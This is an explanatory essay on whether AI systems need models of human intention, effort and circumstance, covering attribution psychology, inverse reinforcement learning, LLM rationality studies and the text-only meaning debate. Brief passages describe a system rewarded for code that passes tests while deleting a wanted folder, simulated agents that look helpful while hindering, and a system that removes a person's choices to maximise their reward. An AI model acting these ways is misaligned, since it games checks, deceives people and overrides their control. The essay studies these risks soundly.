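# Whether AI systems need to model human intent, effort and situational context

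## How people judge what others want, how hard they try and what they face

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. It lets a person judge, often quickly and from little evidence, what someone is trying to do, how hard they are trying and what circumstances they face. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, write software and run errands at people's request. Researchers disagree about whether those systems learn to make the same judgments from their training, and whether they need to in order to act in line with what people value.

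A colleague promises to check the figures in a report by Thursday, but on Friday they are still unchecked. If she never meant to do it, she made the promise to end the conversation. If she meant to but gave it ten minutes, she was careless. If she worked on it for two evenings and then found that she had no access to half the data, most people would excuse her, and some would thank her. If she had wrongly heard that the deadline had moved to Monday, she does not know that she is late. The figures are unchecked in every case, but people's judgment of her depends on her intention (what she was trying to bring about), her effort (the work, time and thought she spent) and her situation (the options, constraints and information she had).

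### Heider's analysis of action

The psychologist Fritz Heider gave the classic analysis of such judgments in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). He wanted to set out the network of concepts that ordinary people use to think about behaviour, including "can", "want", "intend" and "ought". Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, describe him reading children's stories, fables, dramas and novels to extract principles from them.

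In Heider's account, the outcome of an action depends on whether the person tries and whether the person can. Trying consists of an intention, which directs the action, and exertion, which is how hard the person works at it. Whether the person can depends on their ability relative to the difficulty of the environment. An accountant may take five minutes to finish a spreadsheet that a new recruit cannot complete. *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation* (Weiner and Kukla, 1970) points out that, for Heider, reaching a goal requires both trying and being able. An observer who sees only that a colleague delivered nothing therefore cannot tell whether the colleague didn't try or wasn't able to do the task. Chance also affects the outcome, and *How people explain their own and others’ behavior*, an article on everyday causal explanation, lists Heider's causes of success and failure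 as effort, ability, task difficulty and luck.

Ability and difficulty also determine how much of a burden an action is for a particular person. Two evenings of work take the same effort from a colleague with a free week as from one with a newborn at home, but they are a much greater burden for the new parent.

Heider used "intention" narrowly. In a passage that Malle and Ickes quote, it refers to "what a person is trying to do". He treated the reasons behind an intention separately, analysing them briefly as desires and beliefs. The colleague who intends to check the figures may do so out of loyalty, from fear of her manager, or because she cares about accurate reports. What she cares about across many situations is a value, and an observer can be right about her intention and wrong about her values. Similarly, an AI assistant that correctly works out what a user is asking for has identified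 an intention, but may not have identified why the user wants it.

Heider distinguished intended actions from things that merely happened by looking for what he called equifinality, meaning that the end stays fixed while the means vary. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates the idea with iron filings and a magnet. If a wall is put between them, the filings stop, whereas a person whose way is blocked tries another route. If the colleague who cannot open the database phones around the office to find someone who can, that is good evidence that she meant her promise.

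Later psychologists took up only part of this scheme. Those studying attribution, or how people explain the causes of behaviour, mostly asked whether observers attribute an action to the person or to the situation, and found that observers tend to give the situation too little weight. Malle and Ickes argue that this misreads Heider, whose central distinction was between intentional and unintentional behaviour. For example, sadness at the thought of a dead brother comes from within a person but is unintentional. Heider also distinguished why someone succeeded or failed from why she acted at all. Rating whether she or her circumstances caused the delay can partly explain why the figures are late, but it doesn't show whether she ever meant to check them.

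People's judgments follow these distinctions. Weiner and Kukla describe a 1964 study by Schmitt about an unpaid debt, in which participants often invoked a moral obligation when the borrower was able but unwilling to pay, and rarely when the borrower was willing but unable. In their own first experiment, Weiner and Kukla asked 20 male university students to act as schoolteachers and give gold stars as rewards or red stars as punishments, knowing each pupil's exam result, ability and effort. Pupils with better results received more gold stars. Pupils who had tried received more reward and less punishment than those who had not, and among pupils with equal results and effort, those of low ability were treated better than those of high ability. The effect of effort appeared again among 18 high-school students from a poorer community and 47 trainee teachers. The effect of ability was weaker among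 the trainee teachers and absent among the high-school students. The pupils were imaginary and the samples were small and American, so the direction of the effort effect is more reliable than its size.

People also consider whether an action made a difference. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, gives the example of a young child who tries to help with the grocery shopping but slows the parent down. In their experiments, participants watched a red figure try to reach a star in limited time while a blue figure moved boxes into or out of its path. In two scenarios, participants rated blue's intention to help and its effort similarly, but gave blue more credit in the one where red could not have succeeded alone. Across three experiments, the model that best matched people's judgments of responsibility combined estimates of blue's intention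 and of how likely it was that the outcome would have been different without blue. People presumably consider both when they judge artificial helpers too.

### Working back from an action to its reasons

Nobody can observe an intention directly. Heider, who began as a theorist of perception, treated perceiving people as a special case of perceiving things. An observer reconstructs a stone from the light that reaches her eye, and another person's beliefs and desires from movements and words. Reisenzein and Rudolph explain in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology* that, besides sense data, the observer needs a great deal of implicit knowledge about the inner workings of people, which amounts to a folk theory of mind. If the same holds for machines, a system that receives only a record of behaviour has to get that knowledge from somewhere.

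In 1944, Heider and his student Marianne Simmel published a film of moving geometric shapes, which viewers almost invariably described in terms of love, power, fights and reunions. Malle and Ickes point to a remark in Heider's autobiography that he had planned the small triangle and the circle as a couple and the big triangle as a bully. The viewers were therefore recovering a story that Heider had put there. Psychologists usually cite the film as proof that people project minds onto anything that moves, but it is better evidence that people are skilled at recognizing intentions.

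There is less agreement about how people make these judgments. According to simulation theory, an observer mentally re-enacts the action and consults her own experience. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a paper calling for AI with humanlike common sense, notes that some studies challenge this theory by finding that infants can process goal-directed actions before they can perform them. According to another account, based on a principle of rationality, the observer looks for a goal that would make the action sensible in the circumstances. This second account is easier to apply to a machine, which has no early experience of reaching and grasping to draw on.

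Inverse planning turns the principle into a calculation. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and asks, for each goal they might have had, how likely a sensible person with that goal would have been to act that way in that situation. It then weighs the answer by how plausible the goal was beforehand:

P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal)

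Suppose an observer is 80 per cent confident that the colleague meant to keep her promise. With nothing in the way, a sincere person fails to deliver perhaps one time in ten and an insincere one nine times in ten, so silence on Friday cuts the observer's confidence to about 31 per cent. Now suppose the observer learns that the data were out of reach, so that nine in ten sincere people would have failed, along with all the insincere ones. The same silence then lowers the observer's confidence only to about 78 per cent, which shows that how much an action reveals depends on the situation.

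The same term of the formula also covers effort, since people seldom work hard for a goal that matters little to them. An observer may have to estimate the effort as well, especially when the work is mental. In *Perceiving others' cognitive effort through movement* (Székely and Michael, 2023), 462 adults judged how hard an agent was working to decipher a captcha (a distorted text that websites use to screen out bots). Only the time taken consistently affected their ratings.

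Wu and colleagues' program infers the blue figure's intention by inverse planning, one move at a time. In their first experiment, its estimates correlated with participants' at 0.93. That is a close match, but every box and path in the experiment's tiny world is in plain view, unlike the colleague's access rights, other deadlines and newborn.

Value learning is the research field that tries to get AI systems to infer what people value from evidence such as choices, words and corrections. Researchers often represent the result as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes. Value alignment is the wider project of making AI systems act in line with human values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on it in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found the definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some papers treat alignment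 as coordinating objective functions. McKinlay and colleagues prefer to define it as an ongoing process between people and artificial agents, in which abstract values have to be expressed in diverse contexts. A system might in principle learn someone's values just once under the first definition, but under the second it would have to keep interpreting situations for as long as it was in use.

### What today's training rewards

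The AI systems that most people use are large neural networks that do not run inverse planning as a separate program. Developers train them in stages, none of which directly scores them on how well they judge a person.

The first stage is text prediction. The network receives an enormous body of text and predicts each word from the words before it (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actual next word more probable. Judging intention, effort and situation improves predictions when the next words depend on them. For example, what a character in a novel says about a broken promise may depend on whether the other character meant it. Training does not reinforce judgments about things that leave no trace in the text. Writers rarely record how long a sentence took them, or facts about their surroundings that seemed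 too obvious to mention, so training probably reinforces judgments of effort and situation less than judgments of intention.

Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. In the usual version, raters compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score well on that prediction. This rewards good guesses at what the user intended, as far as raters can recognise them. The rater typically sees the request and the answers but knows little else about the person who asked. The training therefore does not reward a model for considering constraints that the rater cannot see, or how hard that particular user would find it to follow the advice.

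Another method is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The reward depends only on the check, so nobody's effort or situation affects it unless the task is about them. The check covers only the part of the task writer's intention that they thought to write down. Code that passes every test but deletes a folder its owner wanted to keep still receives the full reward, unless one of the tests covers the folder.

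A model may learn to make judgments that training does not reward, as a by-product of learning something that training does reward. For example, predicting dialogue well could require a fairly good theory of mind, whether or not the developers intended the model to have one. Only experiments can show to what extent this happens.

### The argument for a human model

The case for building knowledge of people into AI systems uses the term "human model" for whatever in a system links a person's values and situation to their behaviour. It has four premises, the last of which doubles as the conclusion:

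1. Actions express values only together with effort and situation.
2. Serving people requires recovering their values.
3. Training on text or on task success does not reliably yield the judgments that this requires.
4. Developers must therefore give AI systems a human model, or train them specifically to have one.

The late figures illustrate the first premise, which also has a mathematical version in which the same choices are consistent with many different sets of values. The second is easier to doubt, because a good librarian serves readers without ever learning their values, largely by finding what they ask for and leaving them free to use it as they like. The third is about particular machines at a particular time, so evidence for it soon goes out of date. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues,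 2025) found that three language models judged collaborators mostly by how much they did, whereas people looked at how hard the collaborators tried or could have tried. Newer models have since replaced those three. The step to the fourth premise assumes that developers know enough about people to supply a better model than the system would have picked up unaided.

Whether an AI system needs to model people also depends on whether the aim is usefulness or safety. A system that translates letters or repairs broken code can be very useful with hardly any idea of who is asking, because the user sees most mistakes and corrects them. Safety is a stricter requirement, because a system with access to someone's bank account can do lasting damage by misreading a single instruction, even after a long record of good service. A good model of people does not make a system safe by itself, however. In Wu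 and colleagues' second experiment, some versions of the blue figure took account of what red believed about them and could use this to look helpful while hindering.

"Model" also has two meanings. It can mean an explicit component, such as the variable in Wu and colleagues' program that represents how much blue wants red to succeed or fail. It can also mean an implicit representation, which consists of patterns of activity inside a neural network that nobody designed but that vary with what a person wants or faces and affect what the network does. A chatbot's lack of an explicit component is no evidence that it lacks an implicit representation. Most current systems fail the fourth premise by design if it requires an explicit component, but some may already meet it if an implicit representation is enough. In that case, the difficulty is finding out whether they do. An engineer can see a wrong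 assumption in an explicit component and change it, but in a large network she would first have to locate it.

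## Why choices alone do not reveal what a person values

Inverse planning works back from an action to the goal behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from a record of behaviour to a reward function, and so to what the person values. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their method assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible and looks for a reward function that would make this true.

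Ng and Russell found that many different reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. Even a reward of zero for everything does so, as Mario Martin points out in lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning, because every possible behaviour then scores equally. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but that function may not match what the person actually wants.

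People also make mistakes. A system that takes every action for the best one available will conclude that a driver who misses a turning wanted a longer drive. Many researchers therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, with random error set by one parameter. It is one of the three standard assumptions that Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list. The other two are perfect choice and a close mathematical relative of Boltzmann rationality. The formula is:

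P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here s is the person's current state, a is an action, and P(a | s) is the probability that they take it. Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then act as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The exponential, exp, makes these totals positive, and dividing by the sum over every available action b makes the probabilities add up to one. The error parameter β sets how closely choices follow reward. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and when it is very high they almost always take the best option.

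### One record of choices, several explanations

For a single choice between two cafés, A and B, the formula shrinks to:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R_B − R_A)))

R_A and R_B are the rewards the person gets from cafés A and B. If the person picks café B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are three to one, so β(R_B − R_A) must equal the natural logarithm of 3, which is about 1.1. The record of visits determines only this product, not β or the difference in reward separately.

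| Error parameter β | Reward difference (B minus A) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | The person mildly prefers B and chooses with moderate care |
| 0.11 | 10 | The person strongly prefers B but chooses carelessly |
| −1.1 | −1 | The person prefers A but systematically picks the wrong café |

More visits would make the percentage more exact but would not distinguish between the explanations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their routes, notes the same problem: if the reward and the noise grow in proportion, the observed choices stay the same.

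An assistant that books lunch needs to know which explanation is right. If the person mildly prefers B, a small discount at A might change their choice, but it won't if the preference is strong. If they really prefer A, and end up at B because it comes first in an app's list, the assistant should book A every time. Seeing the person choose at different prices would show roughly how much money the difference between the cafés is worth to them, but only if they consider the cafés as carefully as they consider the prices.

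The ambiguity grows when choices have delayed effects. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour then depends on what a person wants, how heavily they discount the future and what they believe will happen next. A man who never goes to the dentist may not mind toothache, may mind it but care little about next year, or may believe his teeth are fine. If a researcher is wrong about his beliefs, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits his behaviour perfectly, and its predictions may fail when his circumstances change.

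### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether this principle can identify what a person wants from how they behave. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. It also assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does.

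Even then, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because each one would produce that behaviour under some planner. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some possible reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann applied Occam's razor by measuring an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations are very short by this measure, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by pure reflex. Another is that they want exactly what they do at each moment, so they never make a mistake. A third is that they want the opposite of everything they do and fail every time.

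A sensible explanation has to state how large each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of those shoppers would have to include that difference. It would also have to distinguish wants from errors, and people draw that line differently across cultures and sometimes from day to day. None of this information is in the behaviour, so the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and Occam's razor rules it out.

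That last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with arguments about human psychology and by noting that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple way to separate wants from errors. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

Their result about reversed values is better supported. If every want in the sensible explanation is reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The program becomes barely longer. In any ordinary programming language, then, simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The café-goer with a β of −1.1 is a small example.

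### What narrows the options

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions that people did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they are about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonably sensible behaviour. Even a modest assumption can exclude many explanations. For example, if people are more likely to choose what they want than what they don't, then β is positive and the café-goer does not secretly prefer A. The ambiguity result is therefore an argument against learning values from behaviour without any assumptions, which no working system does.

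Knowing how the person reaches decisions also helps. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. She wants opposite outcomes in the two cases but makes the same choice. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to be sure that the part labelled as estimating from the cards really did so, and the parts of a human brain don't come with such labels.

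Researchers can also assume a structure for the decision process and estimate preferences and errors together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using language models that played three games about shared resources. They allowed for short-sighted planning, discounting of the future, a habit of repeating earlier moves and occasional lapses. To check their results, they instructed the models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities. The estimated preferences broadly matched the instructions, and a description fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others, which standard preference questionnaires did not consistently do. Prediction across games is good evidence that the estimates capture something stable. However, it could not distinguish a player who pursues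 its preferences from one who has the opposite preferences and plans against them, because both would make the same moves in every game. The assumed structure has to rule out the second player. Evidence about effort, such as how long someone hesitates, can also help to distinguish a weak preference from a careless choice.

Asking someone which café they like can settle in seconds what a year of visits leaves open, but the answer can be hard to interpret because people choose their words for several reasons at once. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The model has its own error parameter, which works like β. In the original study with people, speakers who wanted to be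 both honest and kind described a one-star cake as "not amazing". A listener who understands politeness can tell that the cake was bad, whereas one who takes the words literally might think it was good. Murthy and colleagues could estimate the speaker's priorities because they had specified the real opinion in stars. Someone who receives a compliment at home has to estimate both the opinion and the priorities. Speech is therefore much richer evidence than silent choice, but interpreting it also requires a model of the speaker.

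### How accurate the model of people has to be

Any assumption about how people choose will be partly wrong, which researchers call misspecification. This matters if a small mistake in the assumption can lead to a large mistake about what people value.

A wrong guess about β is mostly harmless. Skalse and Abate proved that a system which otherwise describes a person correctly can assume the wrong β and still rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the person would, because the mistake multiplies every reward by the same factor. (A negative β would reverse the ranking.) The mistake matters when a system weighs one person's wishes against another's, because the more careful chooser will seem to care more. It also matters if β varies within a person. Someone who picks cafés carelessly but spends weeks comparing phone contracts will seem to care less about coffee, relative to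 money, than they do.

Other mistakes can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all ways of behaving identically. They proved that if a system is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, the reward function it infers is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the person's own, a distance at which the two have almost nothing in common. The same holds if the system is slightly wrong about what each action leads to.

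Such a tiny error can do so much damage because the reward function is ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, even when the researcher knows the person's discount rate and the effects of every action. For example, suppose a system assumes that a person gains a bonus on arriving at a café and loses it on leaving. The two cancel out, so the bonus changes none of the person's choices, and no record of those choices could show whether it exists.

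The cancellation is exact only at the right discount rate. Suppose the system discounts a reward to 95 per cent of its value for each step of delay. It can then add 950 points for arriving and subtract 1,000 for leaving one step later, since the later 1,000 counts as 950. If the true figure is 96 per cent, the loss counts as 960, and a café that the person feels neutral about appears 10 points worse than it is. The error grows in proportion to the imaginary bonus, which could be any size.

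This result describes the worst case. A system that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to wrongly infer a 1,000-point bonus, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided that the true one remains. Their scale is also strict because it ignores how strong preferences are. Someone who picks café B 51 per cent of the time and someone who picks it 49 per cent count as complete opposites, although neither would mind much if an assistant confused them.

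*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It also proves that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but its example needs a person who behaves oddly at exactly the points the system observed. Under a milder assumption, roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it, the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. For example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Most people seem to meet this condition in most choices, although the paper also gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

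Hong and colleagues then tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids with a distant goal, a closer but smaller prize and lava to avoid. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, and others overestimated their control over where they went. The inferred reward became gradually less accurate as these biases grew. The researchers also collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers shifted the assumed player from near-perfect to one that imitated these people.

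Hong and colleagues show that the damage from a wrong discount rate is limited in proportion to how wrong it is, while Skalse and Abate prove that in general there is no such limit. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the behaviour, which excludes imaginary bonuses. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. It was a reasonable assumption in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where the system had to find only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Their limit offers less protection to a system that has to work out what someone wants from their career, because that system has much more room for error than one that already knows the person is trying to land.

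Knowing what kind of error a person makes can be more useful than estimating precisely how often they make it. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a biased person as merely Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the bias did when the system knew about it. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see the large one further off. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the small reward must be worth almost as much as the large one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with a particularly common case, people whose choices change because they are still learning.

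### What language models assume about people

Large language models may pick up assumptions from their training about how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using gambles such as a choice between a certain $5 and a 50 per cent chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options have an expected value of $5. According to expected-value theory, a rational person takes the gamble with the higher expected value.

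Liu and colleagues asked five models to predict people's choices on 9,831 gambling problems from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that maximize expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the value-maximizing choices and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

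Step-by-step reasoning brought the predictions much closer to the rational choices but only slightly closer to the choices people made. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the rational choices rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while its correlation with human choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

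They also tested the opposite direction, inferring preferences from choices. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, choosing a sweet over two others is better evidence of liking it than taking it when nothing else is on offer. With reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 in a version that used electric shocks instead. For sweets, the human rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes choosers are rational.

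Liu and colleagues conclude that language models have learned people's expectation that others will act rationally, rather than how people actually act. This is plausible, but the two experiments do not quite prove it. Picking a favourite sweet is much easier than weighing probabilities, so people who assume that others can pick their favourite may not be overestimating them. A more direct test would have asked people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, which Liu and colleagues did not do. They do cite earlier research that supports their interpretation, in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves.

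The models they tested are now several generations old. Newer evidence points in the same direction, although most of it concerns how models choose for themselves. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximised expected gains unless told to do otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models chose between gambles almost as an ideal calculator would. People were much less consistent, especially when they could lose money.

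A guessing game comes closer to testing what models expect of people. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. A player who expects everyone to reason perfectly picks 0, which usually loses against real people. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), most models picked lower numbers than human players did; Llama was the exception. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, published by the researchers' university, explains that the models often lose because they expect more logic from their opponents than people show. A model could also pick a low number because it solved the game as a textbook problem without considering its opponents. None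 of these experiments repeats Liu and colleagues' prediction test on the models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how much those models still overestimate people's rationality.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points out that agreement between the choices of people and models does not show that the same process produced them, and a closer match would not show this either. In the same way, the café customer's choice alone does not show what the customer values.

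### Whether to copy human judgment or correct it

Suppose a woman buys an extended warranty with every kettle and toaster. If she is rational, this suggests that she dreads breakdowns. But people tend to be overcautious about small chances of loss, so she may prefer to have the money. An assistant would keep buying warranties for her under the first explanation but stop under the second.

Liu and colleagues propose training some models to match what people expect of one another and others to match what people do. The right choice depends on the task. When an assistant interprets a message, it should largely copy human judgment, because the writer chose the words for a human reader. When it predicts whether someone will keep up a savings plan, it should correct human judgment, because the prediction can be checked against people's real behaviour.

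No such standard exists for values. To treat the warranties as a mistake, an assistant must first assume something about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that it cannot infer this from behaviour alone. The obvious alternative is to ask the woman for her own opinion, but they note that people's accounts of their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

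Correcting for a person's mistakes is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system aims to maximise a person's reward and believes that the person chooses badly, it can do better by taking the choice away from them. If the system is wrong about what the person wants, it then removes the behaviour that would have revealed the error. An assistant can avoid this by telling the woman what the warranties have cost her and leaving the decision to her. Her answer is new evidence about what she wants. Assistance games keep the assistant uncertain about the goal it shares with the person for the same reason.

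## Whether a system trained on text can learn what people mean

At noon a woman messages her assistant, "Can you move my three o'clock?" She means that the assistant should reschedule her three o'clock meeting, though her words are literally a question about whether the assistant can move something called a "three o'clock." Her goal is to reach her son's school by half past three, because his chess club isn't running today. Her motive is to keep him from waiting alone at the gate.

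The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. On his account, speakers mean something when they intend to produce a response in a listener and intend the listener to recognise that intention. The woman's meaning and her goal are both intentions, whereas her motive is closer to a value.

An assistant can go wrong at each of these levels. If it takes the sentence literally, it answers "Yes" and does nothing. If it understands what she means but not her goal, it may move the meeting to a quarter past three, which fits her request but doesn't help her. If it knows her goal, it can pick a time tomorrow. If it also knows her motive, it can suggest that a neighbour collect the boy if the meeting can't be moved.

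The sender's goal is harder to infer from her words than her meaning, and her motive is harder still. Almost everyone who sends this message wants a meeting rescheduled, but one may need more time to prepare, another may be avoiding a colleague, and a third may want a late lunch.

### The argument that text cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what people mean. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to communicate, and understanding as working out the intent from the expression. A listener does this by combining the conventional meaning of the words with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. For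 example, "three o'clock" conventionally means a time of day, and only a listener who knows about calendars would take it to mean a meeting.

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding an expression means recovering the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents are about things outside language, such as meetings, bank accounts or imaginary worlds.
3. A language model that learns only by predicting text receives nothing but form.
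4. Form alone does not contain enough evidence to learn how form relates to anything outside it.
5. Such a model therefore cannot learn to understand language.

A thought experiment supports the premise about evidence. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

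The octopus handles small talk well, because such messages are mostly social and only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to messages with similar wording. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick, so it can't suggest anything useful.

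Bender and Koller typed a similar plea for help with a bear into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this might not change Bender and Koller's minds, judging by what they wrote about machine translation. They suggested that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If we treat every success as evidence that the task didn't require understanding, we can no longer use their argument to predict what a system will be unable to do, which is what someone who needs a meeting moved would want to know.

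They also argue that the amount of text makes no difference. People keep forming new intents, so an octopus without access to meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that the octopus can only memorise, when the dispute is about whether it could work out from the messages what kind of person B was and what B was trying to do. If it could, it would be able to produce suitable replies to messages it had never seen.

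Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or from records of successful conversations. They also accept that computer code could teach it some meaning if the code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs and the developer has equipped the system to interpret them. Current assistants also learn from people's ratings and from running code, and many process images, so the premise that they receive only form is false. The argument still applies to the first stage of their training, text prediction, from which they get most of their knowledge of people.

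LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. LaCroix compares an AI system to an estate agent or a chief executive, who acts for someone else and knows different things from them. The more complicated the task, the more information the two have to exchange, and LaCroix argues that only language can convey enough of it. If LaCroix and Bender and Koller are all right, a system trained purely on text could never be robustly aligned, however well it wrote.

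### What a good predictor of text has to infer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from how text comes about. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something because of them, and chooses words to carry out the intention. A language model sees only the words. But the words that come next depend on who is writing and why, as a formula makes clear:

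P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(next words | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

The sum runs over possible writers, each with a particular set of beliefs, desires and intentions. The last term is the probability of each writer given the text so far, so calculating it is inverse planning with words as the observed actions. A neural network doesn't have to calculate this sum, but one that approximates it will make better predictions.

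Andreas claims that the language models of 2022 sometimes inferred the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and of the people mentioned in the text, while predicting it. The models' representations of these mental states were approximate and partial. Andreas also claims that the representations influenced what the models wrote, much as a real author's state of mind influences what the author writes.

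A small experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles of ten statements each. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal activity halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type of author, it wrote statements of that type 89 per cent of the time.

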